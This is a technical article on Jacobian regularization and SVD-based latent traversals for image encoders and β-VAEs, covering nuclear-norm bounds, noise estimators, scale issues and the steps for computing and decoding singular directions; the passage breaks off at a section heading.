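Let A be the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, whose nuclear norm is 5. If P is A itself and S is the identity, the right-hand side is ½(17 + 2) = 9.5. If P and S are both diagonal with entries 2 and 1, it is ½(5 + 5) = 5, the smallest value any factorization gives. For single numbers, this follows because ½(p² + s²) − ps = ½(p − s)², which is never negative, so ½(p² + s²) is at least ps and equals it when p = s. For a general matrix UΣVᵀ, the best choice splits each singular value evenly between the factors, with P = U√Σ and S = √ΣVᵀ.

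To use this on an encoder, we split it into two stages, f(x) = f₂(f₁(x)). The first stage, f₁, turns the input into hidden features, and the second, f₂, turns those features into the code. Scarvelis and Solomon write h for f₁ and g for f₂, but we use g for the decoder.

By the chain rule, J = J₂J₁, where J₁ and J₂ are the Jacobians of the two stages. The identity then gives ‖J‖\* ≤ ½(‖J₂‖_F² + ‖J₁‖_F²), wherever we split the encoder. Reducing the right-hand side lowers an upper bound on the nuclear norm, and computing it doesn't require an SVD. If both stages are linear, the right-hand side is weight decay, the usual penalty on the squared weights.

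Scarvelis and Solomon's main theorem (Theorem 3.1) shows that this substitution doesn't change the optimal value. Over all smooth functions, the lowest achievable average of the training loss plus η‖J‖\* equals that of the training loss plus (η/2)(‖J₂‖_F² + ‖J₁‖_F²), where η is the penalty weight. The number of hidden features must be free, and the data must have a probability density over a bounded region. Images that lie exactly on a thin manifold don't meet the density condition, though adding a little noise would fix this. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training reaches the optimal value.

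The inequality above is half of the proof. The other half starts from a nearly optimal f and builds two stages whose combined penalty is only slightly more than the nuclear norm of f's Jacobian. Let UΣVᵀ be the SVD of that Jacobian at a point z. Near z, the first stage multiplies its input by √ΣVᵀ, and the second multiplies by U√Σ and adds a constant. This pair matches f to first order near z, and its penalty there equals the nuclear norm. The construction then divides the region into small cells, uses one such pair in each cell, and smooths over the joins.

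The smoothing step seems to need more argument than the published proof gives. Neighbouring pieces don't generally meet at their shared edge, and smoothing a jump of height c over a strip of width w creates a slope of about c/w. The squared slope, summed over the strip, grows like c²/w as w shrinks, but the proof treats the slope as bounded. The inequality is unaffected, so keeping the easily computed penalty small still keeps the nuclear norm small. However, the penalty may sometimes penalize an encoder more than the nuclear norm it replaces would.

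### Replacing the Jacobians with noise

Scarvelis and Solomon estimate the two Frobenius norms, which still involve Jacobians, by adding noise. Let ε be a vector of independent normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. For small s, f(x + ε) − f(x) ≈ Jε, and the average of ‖Jε‖² is s²‖J‖_F². So we can estimate ‖J‖_F² by adding noise to the input, averaging the squared distance the output moves over many draws, and dividing by s². For the three-pixel encoder, the squared entries of J add up to 18. Noise with s = 0.01 moves its code by an average squared distance of 0.0018, and dividing by 0.0001 gives 18.

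As printed, their Theorem 3.2 allows an error of order s², which could be as large as the quantity we want. But the remainder in the proof is of order s³, so after we divide by s² it goes to zero as s shrinks.

The full regularizer applies the estimate to both stages:

R(x) = (1/2s²) · average of [ ‖f₁(x + ε) − f₁(x)‖² + ‖f₂(f₁(x) + ε′) − f₂(f₁(x))‖² ]

Here ε′ is a separate noise vector with one entry per hidden feature. Training already computes f₁(x) and f₂(f₁(x)), so with one draw of noise the regularizer adds two function evaluations per sample, one for each stage.

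A single draw gives a very rough estimate. For the three-pixel encoder, where the true value is 18, single-draw estimates have a standard deviation of about 23. The relative error is largest when the Jacobian has rank one, so it grows as the penalty brings the Jacobian closer to rank one. This is acceptable in training because the errors average out over many images and steps, but an accurate norm for a single image requires many draws.

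*Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) uses products Jv with random vectors v, rather than noise, to estimate Frobenius norms. Automatic differentiation computes these products without building J and without step-size error. Choosing the entries of v from +1 and −1 gives less variance than using normally distributed entries. Scarvelis and Solomon chose plain function evaluations because such products can take a lot of computation in large networks.

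### Evidence that the regularizer works

Scarvelis and Solomon first tested a problem with a known solution, the Rudin-Osher-Fatemi model, a classic method of removing noise from images. The target function is 1 inside a unit ball and 0 outside it, and the task is to approximate it while keeping the gradient small. In n dimensions, the exact solution is 1 − nη inside the ball and 0 outside it. In two dimensions, the value inside the disc is 0.8 for η = 0.1 and 0.5 for η = 0.25.

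They trained one network with the true nuclear norm and one with the regularizer, in two and in five dimensions. The two objectives converged to nearly identical values, and the errors against the exact solution were comparable. The regularizer gave slightly blurred edges, which they attributed to the noise estimate, but each run took about 45 minutes, compared with 2 hours for the true nuclear norm. They found smooth activation functions crucial, and they raised η to its final value in stages.

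This is good evidence that the approximation is accurate, but it can't show whether the regularizer lowers rank. The function has a single output, so its Jacobian is a single row and has at most one non-zero singular value.

Their denoiser is a better test of that. It learns to clean images from noisy examples alone. The objective is half the squared distance between the network's output and its noisy input, plus the penalty. Without the penalty, the network could reach zero loss by returning its input unchanged. The penalty forces it to stop responding to some directions, ideally the ones that contain only noise.

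The linear version shows why this might work. If η equals the noise variance and there are many more images than pixels, the best linear map multiplies the data's component along each direction by 1 − η/v, where v is the variance of the noisy data in that direction, or by zero if v is below η. With noise of variance 1, the map keeps three quarters of the component along a direction where v is 4, and removes the component along any direction where v is 1 or less. Scarvelis and Solomon show that this is the optimal way to denoise data near one flat subspace. They conjecture that a network with a penalized Jacobian does something similar for images, which lie near a flat subspace only locally.

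Training used about 288,000 ImageNet photographs with pixel values from −1 to 1 and added noise of standard deviation 1 or 2, so the noise was at least as strong as the picture. The scores below are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels (higher is better) on held-out ImageNet pictures and on CBSD68, a standard set of test photographs.

| Method | Needs for training | ImageNet, noise 1 | ImageNet, noise 2 | CBSD68, noise 1 | CBSD68, noise 2 |
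|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM3D, a classical algorithm | nothing | 21.26 | 18.71 | 19.42 | 16.77 |
| Nuclear norm regularizer | noisy images | 23.10 | 21.05 | 21.08 | 19.10 |
| Noise2Noise | two noisy copies of each image | 23.12 | 21.21 | 20.37 | 19.37 |
| Supervised network | clean images with noisy copies | 23.37 | 21.39 | 21.62 | 19.54 |

On ImageNet, the regularized denoiser is 0.27 and 0.34 decibels behind the supervised one, so its squared error is roughly 6% and 8% higher. That is close for a network that never saw a clean image. It is unclear which value of η to use when repeating the experiment, because η is the noise variance in the main text but the standard deviation in the appendix (4 and 2 at the higher noise level).

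Scarvelis and Solomon also plotted the singular values of both networks' Jacobians at one noisy held-out image, scaled so that the largest is 1. The regularized denoiser's singular values fall faster than the supervised network's. The paper includes no other singular values, so for the face encoder whose singular vectors they traversed, we don't know how sharply the values drop or how many directions come before the drop.

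The experiments also don't include a network trained with a plain squared Frobenius penalty, so the faster decay could come from the nuclear norm in particular or from penalizing the Jacobian at all.

### The scale problem

Suppose we divide every code by 100 and have the decoder first multiply it by 100. Every reconstruction stays the same, but the encoder's Jacobian is now J/100, so its nuclear norm is a hundred times smaller. The two-stage penalty can also fall a hundredfold if each stage's Jacobian shrinks by a factor of ten. Training can therefore lower an encoder-only penalty without lowering the rank. As the code shrinks, the penalty's gradient also shrinks, which weakens the pressure towards low rank.

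Worse, the encoder can rescale one direction without changing the others, so the penalty can turn singular values of 5 and 3 into 5 and 0.03. The spectrum then drops sharply, even though the code holds the same information.

Scarvelis and Solomon's face autoencoder penalizes the Jacobian of the encoder but not that of the separate decoder, so the encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking its codes while the decoder scales them back up. This rescaling was probably limited because training lasted only four passes through the data and because the optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay, which discourages very large decoder weights. They don't report the size of the codes or of the Jacobians, so we can't tell how much of the reduction in the penalty came from lower rank and how much from smaller scale.

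In 2011, Rifai and colleagues tied the decoder's weights to the encoder's, so that shrinking the encoder's weights also shrinks the decoder's and makes the reconstruction worse. This only works when the decoder mirrors the encoder, and many modern decoders don't.

A more general solution is to penalize the decoder's Jacobian J_g too. Shrinking the code by a factor of 100 multiplies ‖J_g‖_F² by 10,000, so shrinking it below some optimal scale increases the total penalty. The earlier bound applies here with the encoder as the first stage and the decoder as the second, so half the sum of the two squared norms is at least the nuclear norm of J_gJ, the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder.

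At the best split, the encoder and decoder have the same singular values and rank directions in the same order, so the reversal problem also disappears, as it did for the linear autoencoder with weight decay. However, every direction with plenty of variance ends up with a singular value close to 1, so we can see where the important directions stop but learn little from their order.

We could instead penalize the Jacobian of the whole autoencoder. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution* (2012), Alain and Bengio apply the contractive penalty to the entire reconstruction function. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) lists this approach alongside encoder-only penalties and weight decay on both networks as ways to make an autoencoder contract locally. If the encoder rescales the code and the decoder undoes the rescaling, the reconstruction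 function doesn't change, so rescaling can't lower this penalty. For the same reason, though, the penalty doesn't fix the scale of the code, so the encoder's singular values remain as arbitrary as before.

*On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics* (2026) has two penalties that do fix it. One pushes J_gᵀJ_g towards the identity matrix, and a weaker one pushes the length of J_g v towards 1 for random unit vectors v. If training satisfied either one perfectly, all the singular values of J_g would be equal and there would be nothing to rank, as with the length-preserving model of Gropp and colleagues. A small penalty weight is therefore probably better for our purpose.

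Another option is to normalize the codes. Dividing them by their overall standard deviation rules out uniform shrinking, but the encoder can still shrink individual directions. Whitening rules that out too, by giving the codes the same variance in every direction. But in the two-number example whose inputs have standard deviations of 10 and 1, whitening gives the encoder singular values of 0.1 and 1, so the direction that varies least in the data ranks first.

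### Use since 2024

Work from 2025 and 2026 seems to use Frobenius estimates, which take little compute, more often than the nuclear norm. *Low-Rank Tensor Recovery via Variational Schatten-p Quasi-Norm and Jacobian Regularization* (2025), for example, uses a low-rank penalty to recover missing data, but it penalizes the squared Frobenius norm of the network's Jacobian to encourage smoothness.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) compare the two penalties directly in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*. They study classifiers trained on data so sparse that a model can change its loss on one example without affecting the others. They prove that if we cap the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian J (together with the size of a constant offset), the best classifier has a rank-one Jacobian at every training example x, with each row a multiple of x. Roughly, this is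 because the output at x depends only on how J acts on x, so any other part of J adds to the capped norm without reducing the loss.

Walker and colleagues then trained a network on handwritten digits with a Frobenius penalty, with Scarvelis and Solomon's two-stage penalty, and with a penalty aimed directly at the rank-one solution. Once each was tuned, the plain Frobenius penalty did best, both at producing the rank-one structure and at making the network robust. In a separate experiment on digits, a network trained with it did well on new examples after 329 passes through the data instead of 2,070. These networks were classifiers, and the goal was one specific direction, so the results don't establish which penalty is better for an encoder. But they are evidence against the assumption that low rank requires the nuclear norm, so a plain Frobenius penalty is worth including as a baseline.

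The same study shows that a low-rank Jacobian can be uninformative. In the ideal classifier, the Jacobian has the desired spectrum, with one large singular value and the rest zero. But v₁ is the training image, so moving along it only makes the whole picture stronger or fainter and shows nothing about how images differ from each other. More varied training data weakened this effect, and larger networks strengthened it. An encoder trained on too few images might behave the same way, although nobody seems to have checked.

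The penalty can also be too strong. When Walker and colleagues raised a Frobenius penalty far enough, the Jacobians went to zero and accuracy collapsed. An autoencoder has the reconstruction error to prevent this, but a strong nuclear norm penalty would first remove the directions whose loss increases that error least. With squared pixel error, these may include features people care about, such as the direction of someone's gaze, which changes only a few pixels.

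The penalty changes which directions the code responds to, so training a new encoder with it, or fine-tuning an existing one, can't show us what the encoder of an existing image generator has learned. For that, we have to take the existing encoder's singular values as they are. If they show no clear drop, it's safer to study the leading directions as a group than to interpret them one by one. The penalty is for people who are still building their encoder and are willing to accept somewhat worse reconstruction for a code that is easier to inspect. Scarvelis and Solomon trained their face autoencoder with such a penalty, and its traversals altered facial expression as well as colour.

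## Computing the directions, stepping along them and decoding

The procedure works for any differentiable encoder, whether or not it was trained with a low-rank penalty. Each of the procedure's six steps involves a choice that can change the final pictures.

### Step 1: Fix the function, the layer and the input units

The Jacobian describes one fixed function, so the encoder must return the same code whenever it receives the same image. Switching the network to evaluation mode removes most of the variation. It turns off dropout, which deletes random units during training, and makes batch normalization use stored averages. In training mode, a face's code would depend on the other faces in the batch. For a variational autoencoder, we use the mean of the code's distribution rather than a random draw. Some encoders replace each part of the code with the nearest entry in a fixed list. That replacement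 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so we take the Jacobian of the output just before it.

Next, we choose the layer whose output counts as the code. The choice is obvious in an autoencoder but less so in a U-Net, the network inside many diffusion models, which narrows an image down to a small set of features and then widens it again. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) summed each feature of the narrowest layer over all image positions, because the full Jacobian was too large. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) kept the whole layer, which has 512 features at each of 8 × 8 positions, or 32,768 numbers. The summed version is much smaller, but it doesn't record where a feature changed, so we have to decide which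 positions to alter before we can decode a step along one of its directions.

The u vectors can depend on the units of the input. Many encoders start by dividing each colour channel by its own standard deviation, and differentiating with respect to the values before that division can give different u vectors than differentiating with respect to the values after it. Recording brightness from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 only divides every singular value by 255.

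We can also restrict the analysis to one region of the input, such as the mouth, by setting the columns of J for all other pixels to zero. The left-singular vectors then give the directions in which the code moves when the mouth changes. Haas and colleagues similarly masked the output of a diffusion model to find the directions that change a chosen region most.

### Step 2: Compute the Jacobian or its leading vectors

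A backward pass, the calculation used to train neural networks, computes the derivatives of one output with respect to every input, which form one row of J. Forward-mode differentiation computes one column per pass. An encoder has far fewer outputs than inputs, so we compute J by rows. For Scarvelis and Solomon's face encoder, this takes 700 backward passes instead of 19,200 forward ones.

| Encoder | Inputs | Code numbers (and backward passes) | Size of J in 32-bit numbers |
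|---|---|---|---|
| Face encoder | 19,200 | 700 | 54 MB |
| Same encoder on 256 × 256 colour pixels | 196,608 | 700 | 550 MB |
| Stable Diffusion's encoder, 256 × 256 image | 196,608 | 4,096 | 3.2 GB |
| Stable Diffusion's encoder, 512 × 512 image | 786,432 | 16,384 | 52 GB |

For the first two rows of the table, the simplest method is to build J and call a standard SVD routine. We should request the reduced SVD, because the full version also returns all the input directions that J maps to zero, and storing V would then take 1.5 GB for the face encoder and 155 GB for the pixel version. If we need only the u vectors, we can instead compute the eigenvectors of JJᵀ, which is just 700 × 700. This squares the singular values, so in 32-bit arithmetic any singular value below about 1/3,000 of the largest is lost to rounding error, but the leading vectors are unaffected.

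For larger encoders, we can find the leading vectors without storing J. Forward mode gives Jv for any input direction v, and a backward pass gives Jᵀw for any latent direction w. Each takes about as much compute as a few runs of the encoder. If we start with a random latent vector and keep multiplying it by JJᵀ, it turns towards u₁, because each multiplication scales its component along uᵢ by σᵢ². In the three-pixel example, the vector (1, 0) starts 45 degrees from u₁. It is 7 degrees away after one multiplication and 0.9 degrees after two.

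To find several vectors, we multiply a block of vectors at once and make its columns perpendicular after every pass, because otherwise they would all turn towards u₁. In the pseudocode below, k is the number of directions we want, p is the number of spare columns, which speed up convergence, and q is the number of passes. "Orthonormalize" means make the columns perpendicular and of length 1.

```
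Q ← random matrix, one row per code number, k + p columns
Q ← orthonormalize(Q)
repeat q times:
    T ← JᵀQ                     (k + p backward passes)
    Q ← orthonormalize(JT)      (k + p forward-mode passes)
T ← JᵀQ                         (k + p backward passes)
A, Σ, B ← reduced SVD of Tᵀ     (so that Tᵀ = AΣBᵀ)
U ← QA,  V ← B
keep the first k columns of U and V, and the first k values in Σ
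```

This procedure adapts Rao and colleagues' randomized SVD for decoders, which returns only singular values. It starts from latent vectors because they are shorter than input vectors. Haas and colleagues use the closely related subspace iteration, which has no spare columns and repeats until it meets a stopping criterion. They also describe a version that processes the vectors one at a time to save memory.

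Rao and colleagues set k to 20, p to 30 and q to 2, so the pseudocode needs 250 products. This is a modest reduction from the 700 backward passes for the face encoder, but about 16 times fewer than the 4,096 for Stable Diffusion's encoder. At 512 × 512, the largest matrix the pseudocode stores takes about 160 MB instead of 52 GB.

Two passes may not be enough for an encoder whose singular values fall slowly. Each pass shrinks the error in the k-th vector by a factor of roughly (σₖ₊ₚ₊₁/σₖ)². A hundredfold reduction takes about four passes if σₖ₊ₚ₊₁/σₖ is 0.5 and about 22 if it is 0.9. Singular values converge faster than singular vectors, so settings that worked for Rao and colleagues may not be accurate enough for finding directions. It's best to increase q until the u vectors stop changing.

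Park and colleagues typically compute 50 directions for a diffusion model, which takes three to four minutes on one consumer graphics card. Computing three directions takes about 10 seconds.

An even simpler shortcut needs no derivatives. In *Geometric Decoupling*, Liang, Chen and Lai (2026) nudge an image generator's code along a small set of random perpendicular directions, record how the output changes, and find the leading direction within that set. For an encoder, we would nudge the image instead. A random set of 100 directions out of 19,200 contains only about 7% of the length of v₁, so it would estimate v₁ very poorly, but the estimate of u₁ can still be good. If J has rank one, every nudge moves the code along u₁. The shortcut therefore works best for encoders whose singular values drop steeply.

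To weight J by the data covariance C, we multiply by C^½ before every forward product and after every backward one. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

### Step 3: Check the vectors against the encoder

A mistake in the first two steps can still produce plausible pictures, so we should test each pair of vectors on the encoder. For a small ε, f(x + εv_d) − f(x) should be close to εσ_d u_d. We divide the length of the difference between the two by εσ_d to get a relative error, then repeat with ε ten times smaller each time. If the encoder is smooth, the relative error should fall about tenfold at each step until rounding error makes it rise again. If it levels off well before that, dropout may still be on, or the image may have been preprocessed differently for the Jacobian than for this test.

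This check confirms that v_d and u_d are a matching pair of singular vectors, but not that they are the d-th pair, since any matching pair would pass. With the matrix-free method, we can check the order by rerunning it from a different random start.

The test can also fail because of kinks. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is exactly linear, with a constant Jacobian, until a unit switches on or off, at which point the Jacobian changes abruptly. For example, suppose the first code number is the first input number passed through a ReLU, and the second code number copies the second input. At an input of (0.001, 1), both singular values are 1. At (−0.001, 1), one of them is 0, and small changes to the first input no longer affect the code.

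To see whether this matters, we can compute the leading u vectors for several copies of x with a little noise added. If the vectors differ between copies, we average JJᵀ over the copies and use the eigenvectors of the average, which describe a small neighbourhood around x rather than x alone. People training a new network can avoid kinks by using a smooth unit such as the ELU, as Scarvelis and Solomon did in the U-Net that forms the last part of their face decoder. Changing the units after training would change the function we want to inspect.

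Another option is to use larger nudges on purpose. *Rayleigh EigenDirections (REDs)*, by Balakrishnan, Gadde and colleagues, estimates the Jacobians of image generators from finite differences. For faces, it uses a nudge of length 1, the same length as the steps it then takes through the latent space. This gives the average slope over the nudge, which is less sensitive to kinks but is no longer the derivative at the starting point.

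### Step 4: Choose the distances

The distance α has no natural unit, since an autoencoder can stretch its latent space without changing any reconstruction. Scarvelis and Solomon used values of α as large as 20,000, but we can't tell whether that is far without knowing how widely the codes spread. A better approach is to encode a few thousand images, calculate u_dᵀf(xᵢ) for each, and take the standard deviation s_d of the results. We can then vary α from −3s_d to 3s_d in steps of s_d.

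The starting position matters too. If the code of x is already two standard deviations above the average along u_d, a step of +3s_d takes it five above the average, where there may be no real codes.

A step that is short by this measure can still end far from all real codes. Suppose two code numbers each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, so the codes form a narrow diagonal band. Changing only the first number by 2 moves it 2 standard deviations. But this also moves the code 1.4 across the band, which is 14 standard deviations because the standard deviation in that direction is only 0.1. We should therefore also check how far each new code is from the nearest codes of real images.

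We show both signs of α because the sign of u_d is arbitrary and the two sides can look quite different. If the mouth in the photograph is already closed, one side may open it while the other has little left to change. Comparing the two sides also tests the first-order approximation. Let g₊, g₀ and g₋ be the decoded images at α, 0 and −α. If the decoder is linear over that range, g₊ + g₋ − 2g₀ is zero. Its length divided by the length of g₊ − g₋ measures how far the decoder departs from linearity, without requiring any derivatives. This ratio can miss a departure that is equal and opposite on the two sides, so we can also compare g₊ − g₀ with the prediction αJ_g u_d.

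The encoder has its own linear range, which can be much shorter than the decoder's. To find it, we can compare f(x + (α/σ_d)v_d) − f(x) with αu_d and note the α at which they start to differ noticeably. If the encoder's range ends at 0.5s_d and the decoder's at 2s_d, the pictures decoded between those two points still show what the decoder does along u_d, but they no longer show which changes the encoder is most sensitive to.

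In *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the linearity of a function that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. They compared its actual output with the linear prediction using the cosine of the angle between the two and the ratio of their lengths. At a fairly noisy stage, the prediction stayed close even for a step of length 40, across several networks and data sets.

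Comparing the actual output with the linear prediction by cosine and length ratio can make a function look more linear than it is, because both vectors contain the starting output f(x). Suppose f(x) is (100, 0, 0), the predicted change is (0, 5, 0) and the actual change is (0, 0, 5). The two changes are perpendicular, yet the cosine between the whole outputs is 0.998 and their length ratio is 1. Subtracting f(x) from both first gives a cosine of 0, so comparing the changes is safer. A cosine above 0.95 and a length ratio within 10% of 1 would be a reasonable limit, though no standard exists.

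### Step 5: Follow a straight ray or recompute the direction

The simplest path is the straight ray z = f(x) + αu_d, which keeps the same u_d at every step. The codes of real images probably lie on a curved set, so even a ray that starts tangent to that set will leave it. On a circle of radius 10, a step of 1 along the tangent ends 0.05 outside the circle, and a step of 5 ends 1.18 outside. Over short distances, the gap grows with the square of the step.

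Another option is to recompute the direction after every step, as Park and colleagues do for diffusion models. They take a small step, compute the singular vectors at the new point, and project the old direction onto the span of the new leading u vectors. They then rescale the projection to the old direction's length and repeat. Projecting is safer than switching to the new u_d because singular vectors can swap order or change sign between neighbouring points.

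Park and colleagues move the network's input, so they can compute the next Jacobian at the new input. In an autoencoder traversal we move the code, but J is defined at an image, so we have to decode the new code z, compute J at the image g(z), and project the old direction onto the leading vectors there. Encoding g(z) usually doesn't give exactly z. The recomputed path therefore depends on the decoder as well as the encoder, and an error at one step affects all the later ones.

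Balakrishnan and colleagues compared straight and recomputed paths in a face generator. They wanted to change the hairstyle or the shape of the face while keeping the person recognizable, and they measured identity with a face recognition network. Averaged over 50 starting faces, the recomputed paths changed hair and shape as much as the straight ones but altered identity less. Recomputing was slow, since each Jacobian took 15 to 50 seconds without parallel computation. For both faces and living rooms, they used local directions to satisfy a constraint. The result is good evidence that recomputing helps satisfy the constraint, but they didn't test whether it gives a more accurate picture of what an encoder represents.

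The straight ray is a better default for inspecting an encoder, because a claim that u_d represents a smile is about one direction, and a recomputed path may soon follow another. If the path turns 10 degrees the same way at each of nine steps, it ends up at right angles to u_d. Recomputing is still a useful check, because if both paths show the same change, curvature probably isn't important over that range. The length of a projected unit vector before rescaling also shows how much the direction has turned, with 0.95 meaning about 18 degrees.

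Liang and colleagues measure this turning by computing the leading direction at a point and at nearby points, then dividing the difference between the directions by the distance between the points. Their formula, as printed, doesn't account for the arbitrary sign of a singular vector, so a change of sign alone would count as a very sharp turn. We should align the signs before taking the difference.

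They also look for sudden jumps by recording how far the output moves at each small step along a path. When prompts led a diffusion model to produce unnatural images, its paths were more winding and had larger jumps. We can do the same along a ray by plotting the distance between each decoded image and the next. A single tall spike means the image changes abruptly at that point, which we could easily miss if we decoded only five images. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw such jumps in traversals of living rooms, where objects can appear or disappear, but faces changed more smoothly.

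### Step 6: Decode and compare the images

We decode every code along the path, including f(x), and compare the resulting images with the reconstruction from f(x) rather than with the original photograph. The reconstruction already differs from the photograph in ways unrelated to u_d. All the images should use the same brightness scale, because adjusting each one separately can remove the change we are looking for.

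If a traversal produces no visible change, that is only weak evidence that the direction represents nothing, because the viewer sees the encoder's direction only through the decoder. The decoder may respond very little to steps along u_d.

A decoder can also add detail that the code doesn't contain. Scarvelis and Solomon's encoder receives only the low-frequency coefficients, about a tenth of the numbers in the 256 × 256 photograph. Their decoder produces a coarse image and then passes it through a U-Net, which has to infer any finer detail, such as individual hairs. If this detail changes during a traversal, we can't conclude that the encoder recorded it.

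Some decoders receive information that bypasses the code. In a U-Net, skip connections carry features from the first half of the network to the second without passing through the narrowest layer. When Haas and colleagues swapped that layer's activations between two generated portraits, high-level features such as gender swapped too, but the backgrounds did not. A traversal in this layer may therefore leave the background unchanged only because the background reaches the output through the skip connections.

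A decoder can fail completely on codes far from those it was trained on. When Haas and colleagues moved along random directions in the same layer, the images changed only slightly at first and then quickly lost quality. Steps of the same length along the directions of greatest variance produced clear changes in pose and gender. Broken images at the end of a traversal therefore probably mean we have stepped too far, and we shouldn't interpret them as part of what u_d represents.

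Correcting such images can change what we are testing. Park and colleagues found that adding a direction v to a noisy image x sometimes gave noisy results, so they replaced the step γv with γ[ε(x + v) − ε(x)], where ε is the diffusion model's noise prediction and γ sets the strength. The edited images were better, but this step moves the image along the difference between the two noise predictions, which need not be parallel to v. Their earlier method instead resets the contrast of the predicted clean image after an edit, which would hide a direction that mainly changes contrast. Both corrections are sensible for editing photographs, but for inspection we should show the uncorrected images as well.

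### If the encoder has no decoder

Many encoders, including CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, have no decoder. We can still compute u_d, but we need another way to see what a step along it means.

One solution is to freeze the encoder and train a generator on its codes. Bender and Morik (2026) do this for CLIP with a diffusion model in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*. Their generator takes the CLIP code and a noise image, which they obtain by running the diffusion process backwards on the original photograph. The noise image preserves details such as background and texture. They change the CLIP code, keep the noise image fixed and generate a new picture. Their edits follow directions computed from many codes at once, but the same generator could decode f(x) + αu_d.

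The fixed noise image makes the before and after pictures easy to compare, but it can also prevent a change that the step along u_d would otherwise have made. We can check for this by decoding the same step with several different noise images. Features that change with the noise image don't come from the CLIP code.

This doesn't remove associations that the generator learned from its training data. In the face data set that Bender and Morik used, blond hair often occurs with heavy makeup. If a direction in CLIP represented only hair colour, a generator trained on those faces might still add makeup. We could detect this by using a second generator trained on different photographs, or by encoding the generated image again and checking whether its code matches the one we gave the generator.

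Bender and Morik also used synthetic images of squares to test edits intended to change a classifier's answer. Only 17.5% of the edits changed both that answer and the answer of a second classifier trained to imitate the first. The score doesn't show whether the rest failed because of the direction, the step size or the generator. The method is fast, though, at about 64 images per second on a data-centre graphics card, so running several noise images for every step is practical.

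Another solution is to retrieve real images whose codes are close to f(x) + αu_d. These images contain no invented details, but they also differ from x in many ways unrelated to u_d, such as the person, the lighting and the background. With long codes, changing α may barely affect which images are retrieved. If a code consists of 700 independent numbers with a standard deviation of 1, two random codes are about 37 apart. A step of 3 along u_d typically changes that distance by less than 1, so the other 699 directions almost entirely determine which images are closest.

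We can reduce this problem by measuring distance only within the span of the first few u vectors. Alternatively, we can search for pairs of real images whose codes differ by a vector nearly parallel to u_d, with at least one image in each pair close to x. Looking at many such pairs makes it easier to separate the change they share from accidental differences. If the data set contains no such pairs, retrieval can't show what the direction means near x.

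Instead of either method, we could use gradient descent to search for an image whose code is f(x) + αu_d. Bender and Morik note that such searches are slow and often produce noise that fools the network instead of a meaningful change. Adding a multiple of v_d to the photograph is quicker, but it too can produce unrealistic images, because v_d may include changes that never occur in real ones.

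## How β-VAE traversals work and how they relate to singular vectors

A β-VAE traversal changes one coordinate of the code at a time and decodes the result, without using a Jacobian. This is only worth doing if training has given the coordinates a meaning that they lack in a plain autoencoder. In the β-VAE that Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, single coordinates often controlled one attribute, such as the direction a face points. Nothing in the design obviously explains this, but researchers later found an explanation involving the singular vectors of the decoder's Jacobian.

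### The objective

For each input x, the encoder of a β-VAE outputs a mean f_j(x) and a variance τ_j² for every coordinate j. Training draws a code z from the normal distribution with those means and variances, then decodes it. This distribution is the posterior. Its covariance matrix is diagonal, because the noise in one coordinate is independent of the noise in the others. With squared pixel error, training minimizes the average over the data of

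‖x − g(z)‖²/(2s²) + β · ½ Σ_j [ f_j(x)² + τ_j² − log τ_j² − 1 ]

The first term is the reconstruction error, where s² is the variance of the noise the model assumes in each pixel. The second is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior, a standard normal distribution.

Within the second term, f_j(x)² pulls the means toward zero, and τ_j² − log τ_j² is smallest when the variance is 1. A coordinate with mean 0 and variance 1 for every image adds nothing to the loss, but it is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. A coordinate with mean 2 and variance 0.01 records something precisely but adds 3.81β, so it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than that. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) reports that some coordinates usually become active, with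 little noise, and the decoder ignores the rest.

With β = 1, this is an ordinary VAE. Dividing the loss by β doesn't change which networks minimize it, but turns the first term into ‖x − g(z)‖²/(2βs²). So a β-VAE is an ordinary VAE that assumes noise of variance βs² in each pixel. With a high β, the model treats more of the detail as noise, which is how *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (Allen, 2026) explains the blurring of the images.

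### The traversal and its range

To traverse coordinate j, we encode x and take the means as its code. We then replace the j-th number with a series of values from about −3 to 3, keep the others fixed, and decode each resulting code. Because we replace the number instead of adding to it, the traversal covers the same range whichever image we start from.

The traversal range is meaningful because the KL term fixes the scale of the code. Suppose the encoder multiplies one coordinate's means and noise by c, and the decoder divides that coordinate by c before decoding. In a plain autoencoder, this would not change the loss. In a β-VAE, if the coordinate's codes had variance 1 to begin with, the average penalty rises by β(½(c² − 1) − log c), which is 29.4β for an eightfold stretch and 1.6β for an eightfold shrink. Training therefore settles at variance 1. A step of 1 is then about one standard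 deviation in any active coordinate, and roughly 99.7% of codes lie between −3 and 3 if they are close to normally distributed. The distance α in a plain autoencoder has no such built-in scale.

The prior doesn't guarantee that every point in the range resembles a code the encoder would produce. The penalty applies to each image's posterior separately, so the codes of all images together may not match the prior exactly, and some combinations of values may never occur.

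The range of a traversal also varies between papers. Pastrana (2022), in *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders*, drew a code from the posterior instead of using the mean and moved each coordinate from −5 to 5. Only about one draw in 1.7 million from a standard normal distribution falls outside that range, so the decoder saw almost no codes near its ends during training. In a model trained on handwritten digits with β = 10, moving four of the ten coordinates changed nothing. Another coordinate turned an 8 into a 6 at one end and a 3 at the other, so it didn't isolate one property of the handwriting.

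### Why a diagonal posterior aligns the axes

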